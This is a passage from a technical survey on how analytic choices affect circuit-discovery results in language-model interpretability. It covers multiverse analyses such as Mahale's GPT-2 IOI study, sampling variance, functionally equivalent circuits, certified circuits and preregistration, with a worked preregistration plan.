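To address the repetition in their experiment, Gao and Xiao stopped asking many agents for one analysis each. They instead asked one agent to list every choice an analyst could have made in a published study, and another to reject invalid options. The first agent listed between 138 and 266 options for each of ten papers. Listing options is a promising way to get past an agent's first preference, because the agent has to name even alternatives it would not choose. But the researchers did not try this on the market data, so we don't know whether it would have produced the relative-change approach that all 150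 agents missed. They also acknowledge that an option no agent proposes has no influence on the result.

Interpretability agents are currently more likely to follow human habits when choosing tools than when choosing prompts. The circuit agent could invent new sentences, but it could run only the analyses its designers had supplied. An agent that writes its own code would have more freedom, but it might still choose the same tools because it would have learned about interpretability from the papers and tutorials that made them standard.

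### From survey data to network internals

The percentages from the social-science studies do not carry over to interpretability, because they describe particular models on particular questions, and even a newer version of the same model may choose differently. The general pattern that different models make different choices under identical instructions more plausibly carries over. The search logs from SAEScientist-Bench fit this pattern, although some of those models also ran in different software.

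An agent's defaults might be stronger in interpretability than in statistics, because the literature on network internals is small and relies on a few standard tools, while statistics has a vast literature with many rival traditions. But an agent can intervene on a network repeatedly, which is impossible with data from a 2006 survey. This should make a poor start easier to correct, provided that the agent thinks of the right experiment. None of these studies measured which effect is larger.

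In the social-science tasks, agents received a hypothesis and only had to estimate an effect. Interpretability agents have to propose a mechanism themselves, and default analyses may narrow the range of mechanisms they consider. A spread in estimates is therefore only indirect evidence about which explanations agents consider.

With only small changes, the circuit agent from the *Pitfalls* study could be used to test directly whether first-step analyses steer an agent's explanations. The agent receives its opening results in its instructions, so researchers could replace the logit-lens and attention results with patching results in half of the runs. It already writes down its hypotheses in every round, so researchers could check whether the two groups of runs considered different explanations and whether the difference disappeared with further experiments. Researchers would need to plant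 a mechanism in the network so that the agent could not recall the answer and they could tell which group came closer to it.

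## Rerunning one circuit analysis under thousands of settings

A research team can measure how much its choices affect the results by repeating one analysis under every combination of reasonable settings. The team needs no volunteers and knows which settings produced each result. Several teams have recently done this for circuits in language models, mostly in the small networks on which the field developed its methods.

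### Multiverse analysis and the specification curve

Steegen and colleagues introduced multiverse analysis in 2016. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026) write in *IPMAN* that the original idea was to run an analysis on every data set that reasonable data-preparation choices could produce. Researchers have since extended it to choices of statistical model. One complete set of choices is a specification. The number of specifications is the product of the number of options at each step, so it grows quickly. Three choices with two, three and four options give 24 specifications.

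In 2020, Simonsohn and colleagues proposed the specification curve as a way to display the results. They sort the estimates from smallest to largest and mark below each one which options produced it, so a reader can see whether, for instance, all the large estimates come from analyses that kept outliers. In their best-known example, they ran 1,728 specifications to test a claim that hurricanes with more feminine names kill more people, and found that the result depended on decisions such as whether to remove outliers.

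How often a result appears in such a plot depends on which options the researcher listed, so Linde and colleagues warn against the frequent assumption that the most common result is the most likely to be true. If someone adds three minor variants of one method, that method's results gain weight without becoming more credible.

### Mahale's 15,840 specifications

Mahale applied the method to circuit discovery because of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. He wanted to know whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would file compatible descriptions. He tested GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification (IOI) and fixed his plan before the main run.

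Mahale's software treats the model as a graph with 32,491 connections between its components. A discovery method scores each connection by its estimated effect on the answer, and a threshold rule determines how many connections to keep. Mahale varied seven choices and took every option from a published implementation. Five of his seven ablation methods (ways of replacing the activations outside a circuit) use corrupted prompts, which came in four types, and the other two don't. That makes 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations. With seven scoring methods, two sets of prompt wordings and five random samples of prompts, he planned 1,540 discovery runs, each to be assessed with four metrics and three thresholds, for 18,480 specifications. One scoring method crashed every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold, so 7,561 produced a result.

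Mahale compared pairs of circuits by their Jaccard overlap, which is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The median overlap in his study was about 4%. Two circuits with 100 connections each would have that overlap if they shared 8 connections (8/192).

A program then turned each circuit into a short claim for the documentation, which said whether the circuit was mainly in early, middle or late layers and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed. The flip rate is the probability that two specifications picked at random give different claims. If N is the number of specifications and n the number that give a particular claim, then

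flip rate = 1 − (sum of n(n − 1) over all claims) / (N(N − 1))

Suppose ten specifications split 5, 3 and 2 among three claims. The sum is 5 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 28, and N(N − 1) is 90, so the flip rate is 1 − 28/90, or 0.69. This means that 31 of the 45 pairs disagree.

Mahale's flip rate was 73.2%. The specifications led to nine different claims, and the rate would have been about 89% if all nine had been equally common. The most common claim, reached in 41.1% of the specifications, was that the behaviour is distributed across a large circuit mainly in early layers. The second most common, reached in 28.5%, was that it is in a sparse circuit mainly in late layers.

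Fixing any one choice did not solve the problem:

| Choice | Options | Flip rate once everyone makes the same choice |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | 4 | 59.4% |
| Ablation method | 7 | 70.1% |
| Method of scoring connections | 7 (6 ran) | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 3 | 70.7% |
| Type of corrupted prompt | 4 | 70.9% |
| Prompt wording | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random sample of prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

Mahale regards the two most common claims as contradictory. They are contradictory as documentation, because a reader would learn opposite things about the same model, but they conflict less as descriptions of a mechanism. Redwood's circuit for this behaviour has an early part and a late part. A claim that mentions only the dominant layers can switch from "early" to "late" when the balance between these parts shifts, even if the circuits behind both claims contain pieces of the same mechanism.

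### How much of the disagreement is about size

The circuits ranged from 10 connections to 10,000, which is almost a third of the model. Circuit size explains much of the disagreement, as Mahale emphasises. In his published counts, all 2,692 specifications with 5,000 or more connections led to the same claim, and the totals imply that it was the one about early layers. These specifications make up 87% of those behind that claim. The split between early and late layers therefore largely reflects whether the circuit was very large.

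Differences in size also limit the overlap. A circuit of 10 connections that lies entirely inside one of 10,000 overlaps with it by only 0.1%. By the same counts, about 47% of all pairs differ too much in size for their overlap to exceed 4%, however well they match. The median of 4% is therefore weak evidence of whether analysts who agreed on a size would find the same connections.

Mahale tested for this by removing size from the claim, leaving only the layers, and comparing only circuits of equal size. The flip rate fell to 27.1%, still above the 20% limit he had set in advance for a stable claim. With the full claim, the rate at equal size was almost the same, 27.5%. He reports this rate for each size alongside the rate for random sets of connections.

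| Connections | Specifications | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45.4% | 73.3% |
| 20 | 489 | 33.8% | 66.2% |
| 50 | 519 | 46.4% | 73.1% |
| 100 | 242 | 57.9% | 65.8% |
| 200 | 199 | 51.2% | 63.7% |
| 500 | 236 | 42.6% | 14.2% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51.3% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57.1% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

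Differences in circuit size inflate the headline figure of 73.2%. Among pairs of equal-sized circuits, an average of 27.5% led to different claims, but this average understates how often smaller circuits did so. With 2,000 connections or fewer, about 45% of equal-sized pairs led to different claims. Pairs of the largest circuits never did, because these circuits contain some of nearly everything, and this lowers the average.

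Overall, discovered circuits were more stable than random circuits of the same size, which had an average flip rate of 42.3%, so the methods do pick up something about the model. Random circuits were more stable between 500 and 2,000 connections, but this doesn't show that random selection is better. A random set of 1,000 connections touches every head and MLP in the model, so the program gives all such sets the same description.

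### Whether every setting was worth including

The study covers one model and one task. Mahale has announced a replication on Pythia-160M, a model of similar size from another family, with 924 discovery runs and success criteria he set in advance. He had not run it when he published in August 2026, and no results seem to have appeared by early December.

The threshold rule also eliminated 52.3% of his specifications, and the losses varied widely by metric. Almost every specification produced a circuit with comprehensiveness, which measures how much performance suffers when the circuit is removed. With sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit performs alone, 78% produced none. This makes sense because removing a few important connections can ruin a behaviour that those connections can't produce by themselves. The uneven losses raised comprehensiveness's share from 25% of the specifications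 in the design to 52% of those that survived. Its share is even higher, about 77%, among the pairs behind the 59.4% figure for a fixed metric.

A more basic objection is that a multiverse should contain only specifications that are equally good ways to answer the same question. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (Okubo, 2026) describes a simulated example by Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) in which about 99% of the specifications in a mechanically generated multiverse failed this condition. The same dispute arose in political science over a multiverse of 3.6 billion estimates. A critic re-examined one of its applications and considered only 1,152 of 92,160 specifications justified. The original researchers replied that people also disagree about what counts as justified.

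Mahale includes only options from published implementations. This rules out invented options, but an option that somebody has used may still not suit this task. Few researchers would present 10,000 connections as the circuit for choosing between two names. He also calls his flip rate a lower bound because he left out options that the software lacks. That isn't quite right, because adding a method would lower the rate if its circuits mostly supported the most common claim.

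### Different ablations ask different questions

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives a reason to doubt that all the specifications test the same thing. Replacing the activations outside a circuit with zeros removes all the information in them. Replacing them with their average over similar prompts removes only what varies between those prompts, and preserves, for example, the information that a name should come next. A researcher who uses zeros is therefore looking for a circuit that both makes the model produce a name and selects the right one, while a researcher who uses averages is looking only for a circuit that selects the right name.

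This also explains why ACDC had done better with zeros on the two tiny networks with known programs. Miller and colleagues traced the difference to the reference circuit. In one of the networks, a connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Replacing its activations with zeros erases this information, so the connection belongs to the circuit, but it is unnecessary when the replacements come from another input, because they carry the same positions. When the researchers used the reference circuit that matched the type of replacement, ACDC and two other search methods recovered both circuits perfectly.

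In the IOI case, Miller and colleagues kept Redwood's published circuit fixed and changed only the test. Redwood had reported that the circuit recovers 87% of the full model's logit difference. Replacing individual connections instead of whole components raised the median score well above 100%, and other variations gave scores below 0%. The score also depended on whether they averaged across prompts before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.3. Averaging the differences first gives 1.65/2.05, or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 300%, which average 188%.

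Some of Mahale's pairs therefore compare answers to different questions, and those answers needn't match. Differences in ablation method can't explain all the disagreement, since the flip rate was still 70.1% when all specifications used the same method. But the metric and the corrupted prompts also help define the question, and fixing these choices one at a time doesn't show how much disagreement would remain if all three were fixed together. The flip rate with all three fixed would be a fairer estimate of how often two analysts with the same question reach different answers.

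### Sampling noise and wording

Circuits can also change when the settings stay the same. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts. They used variants of edge attribution patching (EAP) as well as EAP itself, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of patching each connection, all at once. In one test, they drew 100 new samples from the same prompts, with repetition allowed, and searched for a circuit in each. The average overlap between these circuits was 56% across three models and three tasks, compared with about 80% when they paraphrased the prompts or generated new ones.

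Part of the noise is in the connections' effects themselves. Even when the team patched each connection exactly, which they had enough compute to do only in GPT-2 Small, the effect of a typical connection varied between prompts by about half its average. With EAP, the variation often exceeded the average.

Changing the method had larger effects. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on the task of continuing a date range with a later year, one setting gave a circuit of 28 connections and another gave one of 10. They shared three connections, an overlap of 8.6%. Both disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the examples, so this error rate gave no reason to prefer either. On IOI, overlaps for the same model were as low as 7%, but those circuits had at most 12 connections and gave a different answer from the full model at least 69% of the time. Because they barely work, the differences between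 them are better evidence about the search than about the model.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average overlap across at least 100 such samples exceeds 80%. They distinguish instability from non-identifiability. Noise from a small sample or a rough approximation can make circuits vary even if there is one right answer, and better methods could reduce that noise.

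Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reduced some of the variation between circuits found from different samples. The leading variant of EAP changes the input gradually from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, averages the gradient over the steps, and multiplies it by the total change in the activation. Suppose an activation changes by 0.9 in a step where the gradient is 1 and by 0.1 in a step where the gradient is 3. The standard method multiplies the total change of 1 by the average gradient of 2, which gives 2. Multiplying within each step and adding the results gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2, which is much closer to the real effect. With this correction, circuits from different samples overlapped at least as much as before, and often more.

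The correction did not help when the sentences differed. The team searched for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts in which GPT-2 Small has to match a verb to its subject. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between them. This may be compatible with the 80% that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases, because they averaged over many prompts before selecting a circuit and did not paraphrase the verb task. An average can stay stable even when the model handles two groups of prompts differently. If that explains the difference, the choice of templates, which a researcher makes before any opening analysis, may matter as much as the tool.

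### Different circuits that do the same work

Low overlap would matter less if the circuits were interchangeable. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task. The prompt contains five unrelated words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model should predict the target. They used ACDC to find circuits in five Pythia models for words at four levels of frequency and for a mixture. Three samples of each kind per model gave 75 circuits.

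Circuits for different word frequencies differed slightly more than circuits for the same frequency, which could suggest that the models copy rare and common words differently. To test this, the researchers started with the connections that all five conditions shared and added those found in only one. In the largest model, the added connections looked specialised for one kind of word but helped with every kind. They raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the words for which ACDC had selected them and by 73 points on the others, while the same number of random connections raised it by 1 point. In the four larger models, connections shared by at least three conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

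Repeated searches on the same kind of words gave similar results. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three circuits, but a circuit from one sample performed about as well on the other samples as on its own. The same procedure did detect a real difference when the team trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different components. The circuits it found differed in both structure and function.

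Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately searched for circuits that overlap as little as possible. They found two for IOI in GPT-2, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that share only 96. The overlap is 4.1%, almost the same as Mahale's median, yet each circuit chose the right name every time with the rest of the model set to zero, so circuits with little in common can give identical answers. It is less clear whether the intact model uses both, because an optimiser that switches connections on and off until the answers are right may assemble a circuit that the model doesn't normally use.

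Mahale anticipated the objection that his circuits might differ only in structure. He checked which examples each circuit answered correctly and found that two circuits agreed on 60% of them. To correct for luck he used Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. His value was 0.015, so he concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

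That conclusion is correct, but it does not show that the circuits contain different working mechanisms. Average accuracy was 51% at one end of the size range, apparently among the smallest circuits, and 95% at the other. If a correct answer means preferring the right name to the wrong one, as is usual for this task, 51% is about what guessing would give. Two circuits that perform at chance will have a kappa near zero because neither does the task. At 95% there are few errors to compare, and a low kappa may mean only that the errors are random.

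The same correction weakens one piece of evidence that the circuits do the same work. Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits in the four larger models agreed on 78% to 93% of examples. The circuits' average accuracies were between 88% and 96%, and circuits that accurate would agree on roughly 79% to 92% of examples even if their errors were unrelated. The experiments in which connections from one condition helped in the others are much better evidence.

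The two studies also used different search methods. Makou and colleagues chose ACDC partly because methods that rank connections separately, as EAP does, can select disconnected pieces. When circuits were the same size as ACDC's, a variant of EAP reached 2% to 15% accuracy in the four larger models, while ACDC reached 88% to 96%. Mahale used methods from the EAP family, so more of his circuits may have been incomplete. The next step is to take only the circuits from his multiverse that reproduce the model's behaviour well and test whether parts of one can replace parts of another. Until someone does this, the structural differences are good evidence that settings change the reported circuit, but weak evidence that they lead to different mechanisms.

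### Keeping only what survives

Instead of reporting the variation, a researcher can build a circuit from the parts that don't vary. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, do this with a vote:

1. They delete each prompt from the data set with a fixed probability and search for a circuit with the prompts that remain.
2. They repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each connection is in the circuit.
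3. They include connections that appear almost every time, exclude those that almost never appear, and abstain on the rest, which also stay out of the final circuit.

If p is the probability of deleting a prompt and τ is the share of votes a decision needs, the decision holds for every data set within r changes of the original, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

A change means adding, deleting or replacing one prompt. For IOI in GPT-2 Small, the researchers started with 100 prompts and set p to 0.95 and τ to 0.90, so a typical search used about five prompts. The formula gives 9.96, so the result holds under any nine changes, with 99.9% confidence. The certified circuit had 58% fewer connections than the ordinary one and was just as accurate, though it still contained about 13% of the model's connections. The researchers tried several values of p and τ for each task and reported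 the best, which is another analytic choice.

The guarantee covers only changes to the prompts, so a different metric or ablation method could still produce a different certified circuit. In Mahale's study, the random sample of prompts affected the final claim less than any other choice, so certification would have removed little of the disagreement he measured. Certification should help more with the overlap between circuits, which depended on the sample in the experiments by Méloux and colleagues.

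*CIRCUS* (2026) takes one graph of how learned features influence each other, prunes it under many combinations of thresholds, and keeps the connections that survive all of them. This adds only 5.5% to the computing time because the slow step, building the graph, happens once. But since every pruned version comes from the same graph, the method can't reveal an error in that graph.

### Crossing different opening analyses

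All of these studies vary settings within circuit-search methods, and none compares a circuit search with starting from a probe, an attention plot or a sparse autoencoder. They therefore strongly support the claim that defaults affect results, but offer hardly any support for the claim that a default first step narrows the explanations researchers consider. A researcher could work through all 15,840 of Mahale's specifications without considering an explanation that isn't a set of connections.

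A wider multiverse analysis would also vary the opening analysis. Each opening analysis has its own settings, so the settings would have to be nested within it, as Mahale nested the corrupted prompts within the ablation methods that use them. Four opening analyses with six settings each would give 24 starting points. If ten AI agents continued from each, the study would need 240 runs. That is less than a fifth of the number of discovery runs in Mahale's study, though each run would take longer.

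The harder problem is comparing the outputs:

| Opening analysis | What it returns |
|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | A number for each component |
| Activation patching | A number for each component, often at each token position |
| Probe | An accuracy for each layer, for a property the researcher chose |
| Sparse autoencoder | A list of active directions that someone has to interpret |

Jaccard overlap is not defined between a probe's accuracy and a list of directions. All four can provide a ranking of layers, but comparing only those rankings would hide most of what makes the explanations different. A better plan is to let each analyst continue to a written explanation and compare those. Someone then has to decide which explanations count as the same, and the result depends on how finely they divide the categories. In Mahale's study, the flip rate for the same circuits ranged from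 39.5% with two possible claims to 76.8% with twelve.

The organisers could also compare explanations by their predictions. Each analyst would predict what the model will do on new prompts, or after someone disables a particular head, and two explanations would count as different if their predictions differed. This avoids arguments about wording and works for any opening analysis, but it can miss a real difference when two mechanisms lead to the same predictions on every test the organisers thought of.

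With either approach, the organisers should compare how often analysts disagree when they start with the same analysis and when they start with different ones. Okubo recommends a similar split for statistical models that rest on different causal assumptions. Suppose five analysts start with attribution, and four settle on explanation X and one on Y. Another five start with probes, and one settles on X and four on Y. Among pairs with the same start, 8 of 20 disagree, or 40%. Among pairs with different starts, 17 of 25 disagree, or 68%. A single flip rate for all ten analysts would be 56%, and readers could not tell from it that the starting point made a difference.

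## Preregistering an interpretability study

To preregister a study, a team records its hypotheses and analysis plan, with a date, before it sees the results. This commits the team to its choices, whereas a multiverse analysis shows how a result varies with them. Psychologists took up preregistration in the 2010s, largely to prevent p-hacking and HARKing. In p-hacking, a researcher tries several analyses and reports one that gives a significant result. In HARKing ("hypothesising after the results are known"), a researcher finds a pattern and then claims to have predicted it.

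Both habits confuse exploration, which produces hypotheses, with testing, which can refute them. If someone runs 20 independent tests for effects that don't exist, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one will be significant at the 5% level. Similarly, one of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads will always score highest in direct logit attribution. A researcher who picks that head and then cites the same score as evidence has not tested anything. Predicting the head's score on new prompts would be a test, because the prediction could be wrong.

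In a registered report, researchers submit their question, methods and analysis plan to a journal before collecting data, and if the reviewers approve, the journal agrees to publish the paper whatever the results. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, the format began at the journal *Cortex* in 2013, and over 300 journals now offer it. Authors can still add exploratory analyses at the end, but they need the editor's approval for even minor changes to the plan.

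### Evidence from other fields

In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Scheel and colleagues compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary articles. The study cannot separate the effect of preregistering a plan from the effects of early review and guaranteed publication. Researchers may also choose registered reports for hypotheses they are less sure of.

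van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, left out registered reports and matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that had no preregistration. The share of positive results was almost the same, at 69% and 68%. The preregistered studies did have larger samples, with a median of 216 participants against 116. The two comparisons counted results differently, which probably explains part of the contrast. Scheel and colleagues looked only at each article's first hypothesis, while van den Akker and colleagues tried to include every hypothesis, and authors may be keener to find support for their main one.

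The amount of detail in the plan seems to matter. For *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomised trials in economics. Of these articles, 83 reported preregistered trials, but only 44 of those trials had a detailed analysis plan. Among other tests, they checked whether suspiciously many results fell just on the significant side of a threshold. Preregistration alone made no detectable difference. Trials with a detailed plan showed less sign of p-hacking around the 5% threshold, although this may be because careful researchers are more likely to write such plans.

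Having outsiders review the plan may help too. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, examined a registry for research on alleged psychic abilities whose administrators review every plan for a confirmatory study and ask for changes to almost all of them. Of the preregistered hypotheses, 16% had statistically significant support, compared with 46.6% in studies without preregistration. Most scientists think psychic abilities do not exist. If they are right, sound tests should give significant results about 5% of the time. The registry's 16% is much closer to that but still three times as high, perhaps because of flaws that a plan cannot fix, such as participants picking up ordinary sensory cues.

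Researchers often depart from their preregistered plans without telling readers. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) compared 27 early preregistered psychology studies with their plans. Two studies followed the plan completely, one disclosed every change, and the other 24 had at least one undisclosed change, most often to the statistical analysis or the rules for excluding data. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* reports that 15 of 92 published studies in brain-wave research fully followed their plans. *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* examined 459 preregistrations and found that over half of the studies left out a planned hypothesis and over half added a new one. Many departures are harmless, and some improve a study, but readers can judge only the ones researchers disclose.

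### Recorded predictions in interpretability

In 2023, Alex Turner's team studied a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in a five-by-five area in the top-right corner, so the team wanted to know what the network would pursue when the cheese was somewhere else. Team members each wrote down predictions throughout the project to guard against hindsight bias. After finishing the first phase but before publishing its results, the team also invited readers to assign probabilities to a list of possible findings. It promised to share the results whether or not they were impressive.

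One question was whether a linear probe halfway through the network could locate the cheese with over 70% accuracy. Another was whether the team could patch activations so that the network reached the cheese 50%, 70%, 90% or 99% less often, without reducing how often it reached the corner by more than a quarter. Readers also had to divide their probability among three accounts of the network's goals: a single objective, several goals that depend on the situation, or something stranger.

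The third option is useful because it reserves some probability for a mechanism that nobody has described. The forecasts recorded what people expected, which shows whether a result was surprising. But unlike an analysis plan, they mostly did not specify how the team would reach its conclusions. Several questions were about what the team "will conclude", so a forecast could come true because the team shared the forecaster's assumptions.

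Interpretability papers with more formal plans appeared in 2026. *Not One Belief* (2026) tested what happens inside a language model when a user tries to talk it into a wrong answer. One hypothesis was that a probe would be better than the model's stated confidence at predicting whether the model's next answer would be correct. The probe's advantage was 0.06, with an uncertainty interval that included zero. The other hypothesis was that stated confidence would rise under persuasion, but it fell by 0.17. Both hypotheses failed, so the paper labels nearly everything else exploratory. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) reports the opposite of what it predicted about the geometry of sparse-autoencoder directions in Google's Gemma model. Because the plan was frozen, readers have less reason to suspect that the researchers searched for a surprising result.

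*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues for setting numerical pass marks before the analysis, so that researchers can't quietly replace a failed claim with a weaker one. It credits these marks with three of its most useful results, all of which began as clear failures. These examples show that preregistration is feasible in interpretability, but they are too few to show whether it makes published claims more reliable.

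### A plan for one circuit claim

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) defines a task by a distribution of prompts, a rule for the correct answer and a measure of success. A circuit claim also needs a rule for replacing activations. A preregistration should specify all of these, along with the mechanisms being compared and the result that would distinguish them.

Take the sentence about John and Mary from the indirect object task. Suppose a team explores how Pythia-160M handles it, and activation patching points to four heads in the middle layers. These heads seem to tell later heads which name to ignore, but they could do so in two ways: by passing on the repeated name itself, or by passing on whether that name came first or second in the sentence. Redwood's researchers ran a similar test on GPT-2 Small. The team thinks that Pythia-160M uses position, and writes this plan:

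| Part of the plan | What the team fixes |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | The model gives a higher score to the name that occurs once than to the repeated name. If it does so on fewer than 90% of prompts, the team stops and reports this. |
| Prompt distribution | Two-name sentences, with each name first in half of them and every name a single token |
| Held-out prompts | 500 prompts with new names and sentence templates, which a colleague writes and releases once the plan is public |
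| Metric | The logit of the single name minus the logit of the repeated name, averaged over prompts before calculating any ratio |
| Ablation | Replace the outputs of all four heads at the final position with their outputs on a second prompt, and let later layers recompute |
| Control | Do the same with four random heads from the same layers |
| Rival mechanisms | The heads pass on the repeated name, or they pass on its position |

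The team chooses the second prompt so that the rival hypotheses make different predictions. The original prompt is "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", where the repeated name, John, comes first.

| Second prompt begins | Repeated name | Its position | Prediction if heads pass on the name | Prediction if heads pass on the position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "When Mary and John went to the shops, John gave" | John | Second | Mary | John |
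| "When Mary and John went to the shops, Mary gave" | Mary | First | John | Mary |
| "When John and Mary went to the shops, Mary gave" | Mary | Second | John | John |

With the first replacement, for instance, heads that pass on the name still make the later heads ignore John, while heads that pass on the position make them ignore the second name, which is Mary in the original sentence. The third replacement cannot distinguish the rival explanations, but it shows whether the four heads carry the signal at all.

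To measure how far a replacement moves the answer, let d be the original logit difference and d′ the difference after the replacement:

shift = (d − d′) / 2d

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means a complete reversal. The team sets three rules:

1. Changing both name and position must give a shift of at least 0.5, and the control must stay below 0.1. Otherwise the claim about these heads fails.
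2. The position account passes if changing only the position gives at least 80% of that shift and changing only the name gives at most 20%. The name account passes if the reverse holds.
3. Any other result counts as unclear.

Suppose the original difference of 3.0 becomes −1.8 when both properties change, −1.2 when only the position changes, and 2.4 when only the name changes. The shifts are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1. Position alone accounts for 88% of the full shift and the name for 13%, so the position account passes if the control also passes. If changing only the name had reduced the difference to 1.2, the name's share would have been 38% and the result would have been unclear. The heads might then pass on both kinds of information, and the team couldn't present its favoured account as confirmed.

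The team replaces all four heads together because their combined effect may not equal the sum of their separate effects. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) reports a related result for connections between heads. In 171 of 185 cases, the mean squared difference between hypotheses about a connection was more than ten times as large on joint states as on states from patching a single site. The paper treats part of its analysis of trained models as exploratory.

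*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets a higher standard for strong evidence. Patching should restore the behaviour, removing the circuit should destroy it, a simpler replacement should preserve it, and the effect should carry over to new examples. A team that also removes the four heads should decide in advance how to interpret a small effect, since backup heads may compensate.

The 80% and 20% figures are judgement calls, and another team might prefer 70% and 30%, but the plan prevents the team from choosing the figures after seeing the result. If several metrics or ablations are equally defensible, the team could register all of them, as Mahale did with his grid of specifications.

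Proving that a plan came before the analysis is harder in interpretability than in a clinical trial, where the data do not exist until patients enrol. Anyone can download Pythia-160M, run the test in a few minutes and register the plan afterwards. Brodeur and colleagues, who studied published articles, had the same problem. They classed their study as exploratory because they could not prove that they had posted their plan before any analysis. In the example, the colleague's unreleased prompts offer some protection against this, although the team could still have tried similar ones.

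### What happens before the plan

The plan keeps the team's later choices from biasing the test, but it doesn't correct for the earlier choices that produced the hypotheses. Both hypotheses assume that the middle heads send a signal about the repeated name. The team considered these heads because patching had identified them. Patching between prompts that both call for a name misses the components that choose between a name and a pronoun, so the plan omits them too. Passing the test may even narrow the search for mechanisms further, because readers will trust an explanation more after it has outperformed an alternative under strict rules.

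Testing a preregistered mechanism on new prompts does not necessarily rule out alternatives. Méloux and colleagues matched two algorithms to the same exclusive-or network, and both passed the causal test. A team that had preregistered only one of them would have seen it pass. The team would have had to include both in its plan to find out that the test could not distinguish them.

One remedy is to register several opening analyses before anyone looks at the network. A team might commit to direct logit attribution, patching with two types of corrupted prompt, a probe and a sparse autoencoder, and record the explanations each one suggests before running the next. This would stop the team from settling on the first result that suggests a plausible explanation. But a team can only register analyses it has thought of. Li and colleagues, for example, could have registered five kinds of probe for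 Othello-GPT and still labelled every disc black or white in all of them.

Teams could also log every exploratory step, including dead ends. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), a study of how models represent intermediate values in arithmetic, has a table that labels each analysis as a preregistered test, a later analysis with a rule written before the result, exploratory work or a pilot. The preregistered search for the intermediate value at the last prompt token could not be scored because a sanity check failed. An exploratory comparison of prompts that differed in a single detail detected information about the value, and readers can see from the table that this positive result did not come from the original test. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of merging models, keeps every version of its plan and gives a prior confidence for each of its 14 predictions. Seven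 held, four failed and three had mixed results.

A log shows which explanations researchers never tried, although it does not make them consider more. It would also provide the missing evidence about which analyses researchers run first, as Nanda's account of his work on Othello-GPT did for one project.

The most promising remedy is probably a second team that explores the same behaviour without knowing what the first has found. The two teams would then write a joint plan that treats their explanations as rivals. In the Pythia example, a second team that began with the full range of next words might notice the choice between names and pronouns, and the joint plan would then need a metric that can detect it. This roughly doubles the work of exploration, though with AI agents the second exploration could take little of the researchers' time. It also works only if the teams start with different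 analyses, so someone should assign these.

### Audits and stated assumptions

Outsiders can also suggest a rival explanation that a study missed after it is published. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a platform where researchers would continuously review one another's work, partly in response to the dispute over networks that multiply permutations. It would host replications, negative results and partial findings that don't fit into a paper. Users would debate proposed guidelines on pages anyone could edit, and each claim would link to the assumptions and experiments it depends on. If an assumption proved false, the platform would warn people following the claim.

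In their draft ten-step audit of a patching study, auditors define the behaviour, collect the code and prompts, check that the corrupted prompts are realistic, reproduce some of the results, and repeat the analysis with other metrics, corruptions and random seeds. In a made-up medical example, a study claims to have found the components a model uses to flag possible heart attacks, but it measures only the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors instead measure the logit difference between "urgent" and "non urgent", they find that several of these components have little or no effect, so they reject the central claim.

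Continuous review could counter narrowing better than one team's preregistered plan because it brings in people who started with different analyses. But the platform would need many active users, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not recruited any yet. People also get little credit for checking others' work, which the proposal tries to change with public portfolios of reviews and replications.

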